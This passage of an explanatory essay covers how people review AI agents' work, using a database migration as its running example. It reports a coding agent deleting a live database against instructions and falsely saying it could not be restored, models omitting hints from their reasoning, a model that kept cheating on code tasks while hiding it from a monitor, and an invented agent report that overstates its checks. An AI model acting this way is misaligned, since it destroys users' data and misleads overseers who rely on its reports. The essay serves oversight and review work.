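They proved that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computing power as its opponent, but only under certain conditions. The main one is *stability*: small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims must not change the conclusion. A long chain in which every step has to hold tends to fail this condition. For example, raising the probability of each of the 100 steps from 99% to 99.9% raises the probability that they all hold from 37% to 90%. An argument that rests on several independent lines of evidence is more stable. The theorem also concerns an idealised game, so it is an open question whether trained models would play it as intended.

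A program can compare every record in the two databases, so this problem doesn't arise there. It would arise if an agent rewrote 3,000 parts of the application and claimed that none of the changes had introduced a security hole. A reviewer could inspect any one change but not all of them, and even a colleague who suspected a hole might not know where to look.

### What the agent wrote and what it did

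An administrator who reads only the agent's plan and final report is judging the agent's account of the run, which can be wrong. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

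In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The questions were short and the models are old, but the hint was left out often enough that a transcript with no mention of an influence is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

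Reading a model's written reasoning can still help a reviewer catch cheating. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for cheating by a stronger model that was learning to write code. GPT-4o caught about 60% of certain cheats when it saw only the actions, and 95% when it also saw the reasoning. The researchers then penalised the model for writing about cheating. With enough training, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. A reviewer should read both the reasoning and the log, and trust the reasoning less if developers have trained the model to make its reasoning look harmless.

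For the migration, the administrator can put the agent's report next to the servers' own logs. An invented example:

| What the agent reports | What the servers logged |
|---|---|
| "Tested the backup" | The agent listed the file's name and size |
| "Compared the records" | The comparison covered the first 1,000 records |
| "Paused orders for 25 minutes" | Orders stopped for 25 minutes, then again for 21 |

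The backup is untested, 199,000 records are unexamined, and the shop was closed for 46 minutes when the limit was 30, though none of the three statements is exactly a lie. Each pause alone was within the limit, so a reviewer has to look at several actions together to see the problem. OpenAI's July 2026 account of its monitoring describes watching sequences of actions as well as single ones.

### Finding the step that went wrong

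If the administrator finds a fault, she needs to know where it started. In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues built *Who&When*, a benchmark for locating the source of a failure, from failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, human annotators marked the agent responsible and the *decisive error*, the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

Language models then had to identify the agent and the step from the logs. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time. Reading the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while going through it step by step worked better for finding the step. Reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, were not good enough to be useful either. The task is hard partly because the definition depends on what would have happened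 if the agent had acted differently, which no log contains.

*Error Trace Regression*, a 2026 method, compares a failed run with healthy ones. It estimates the probability that the run is already heading for failure at each step, based on the step's position and how unusual it is. On three sets of agent tasks, it found 81% of the root-cause steps, compared with 47% for scoring steps by how low a probability the model itself assigned them and 23% for judging by the final outcome.

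The 81% was measured on different tasks from Zhang and colleagues' 14.2%, so comparing them doesn't show how much better the newer method is. The 81% also doesn't show how many steps the method wrongly flagged. The method still suits a company that has rehearsed, because the clean rehearsals can serve as the healthy runs. If creating the tables took ten seconds in every rehearsal but four minutes in the real run, the administrator can start reading at that step.

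She can then test her suspicion on copies of the servers. She restores the state from just before the suspect step, corrects that step and lets the agent continue. If the run succeeds several times in a row with the correction and fails without it, she has probably found the cause. This takes a few more runs, but she can't confirm the cause from the log alone.

### More work than anyone can read

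All of this takes time, and agents now produce work faster than people can review it. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A researcher who did nothing but review would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. Much of that work surely needs no review, because agents spend time on dead ends and waiting for programs to finish, but researchers also have other work to do.

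Reading speed also limits how much code people can review. In 2006, the software company SmartBear published a study of 2,500 code reviews at Cisco. It advised reviewers to read no more than about 400 lines an hour, because they found fewer faults when they read faster. The figure is only a rough guide, since SmartBear sold review software and people had written the code. At that speed, the 30,000 lines that Codex wrote in about 25 hours would take 75 hours to read, or more than nine working days.

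Splitting the work into sub-tasks lets a reviewer choose which ones to read, but it reduces her work only if she skips some. A random sample will probably miss a single bad sub-task, so she does better by reading everything that can't be undone and sampling the rest. A second language model can also read the rest, although it may make the same mistakes as the first.

### Work that has no quick check

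Reviewers most need time for work that no program can grade. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included such tasks. In one, according to Newsroom America, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two findings are easiest to reconcile if a design can clear the bar without being good enough for METR's staff to want it. Models have evidently improved, but a few grades from expert readers don't support a trend line like the one METR draws for software tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

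Comparing a model's ratings with human ones is one way to measure judgement. METR (2026) also used a set of rated conceptual arguments in September, as one of five tasks in its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. The method's weakness is that it treats the human ratings as correct, so a model would lose marks for noticing something the raters had missed.

OpenAI reported in September that, in its records of ordinary work over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A success rate that includes those runs measures the agent and the researcher together. OpenAI had another AI agent classify the outcomes and counted only tasks whose outcome could be determined, so the figures leave out the tasks that are hardest to judge.

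The November figures show separately what agents do without help. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. This order may partly reflect how easy it is to see failure in each kind of work. A well-written status report can pass with a wrong number in it, while a broken program usually stops. TechRadar also notes that close supervision remains necessary because work that looks complete can need substantial correction.

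### Benchmarks and real work

There is now a dispute over how far results on checkable tasks carry over to other work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that benchmarks select for tasks a machine can grade, and so leave out the messiness of real jobs. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 41 times those he derives from Google's internal data, and he argues that the gap is growing.

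METR had said much of this about its own work. Witkin quotes its list of differences between its tasks and real ones: a program can score every task, which makes the tasks less open-ended; no task involves other agents to cooperate or compete with; and few require the agent to economise on a limited resource. METR wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the models of the time couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's, and that it was unclear how the measured gains corresponded to real-world impact.

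METR gave a similar warning in November 2026 in its study of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and might overstate the real improvement, though the estimate could also be too low. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to verify.

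Naam and METR therefore agree that the chart doesn't measure everyday work. They disagree about how much that matters, which depends on growth rates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) argued that the trend would remain important even if its measurements were off by a factor of 10. A factor of 10 is about 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months if task lengths double every seven months and 13 months if they double every four. Even a factor of 41 would take only about 21 months at the faster rate. But these estimates hold only if task lengths in real work grow as fast as those on the benchmark. If they grow more slowly, the delay gets longer every year.

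Naam finds that at 80% success, task lengths inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's figures suggest faster growth at lower success rates. The company reports that agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. So the length of task at which agents succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months, which at least matches METR's original trend. But researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do, and a few months of data from one company can't settle the growth rate.

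A METR study from August 2025 compared automated tests with human review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from large open-source projects, and its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. When the researchers read the code that had passed, they found none of it ready to use. It lacked tests or documentation, or was poorly written, and they estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix each piece, about a third of the time the whole task would have taken. The model is old and the sample tiny, but in this study the code that passed the tests was mostly done and still needed work before it could be used.

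### Signing off the migration

The administrator should check the result before she reads the agent's report, so that the report doesn't influence her judgment. She uses her own account to look up ten customers of her choice in the live application, including Zoë and someone who has just moved house. Then she places an order and follows it through to the invoice.

Next, she takes the list of commands from the servers' logs. Suppose the agent ran 80 commands, and 22 of them wrote, deleted or sent something. At two minutes each, she can match those 22 to lines of the plan in about 45 minutes. A command that matches no line needs an explanation before anything else happens, even if it seems harmless.

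For each check that passed, she looks up what ran, on which server and on how many records. She also makes sure the comparison still fails on a deliberately damaged copy.

She then takes the month's list of connections to the old server and, without looking at the agent's plan, adds everything else the server did, such as scheduled scripts, reports and backups. Next to each item, she writes the name of the machine that does it now. The space next to the nightly backup is empty, and probably no other part of the review would show that the backup is missing.

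If she is satisfied, she turns the old server off but keeps its disks. Administrators call this a *scream test*, because anyone who still depends on the machine will soon complain, and she can turn it back on. How long she should keep the disks depends on what they cost. Suppose 3.5% of migrations that pass every check still hide a fault, as in the calculation above. If such a fault would cost the company €50,000 without the disks and nothing with them, and half of these faults come to light within a month, then keeping the disks for that month saves

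$$0.035 \times 0.5 \times 50{,}000 = 875 \text{ euros}$$

on average. Disks in a locked cupboard cost much less than that, so she approves the shutdown and postpones the wiping.
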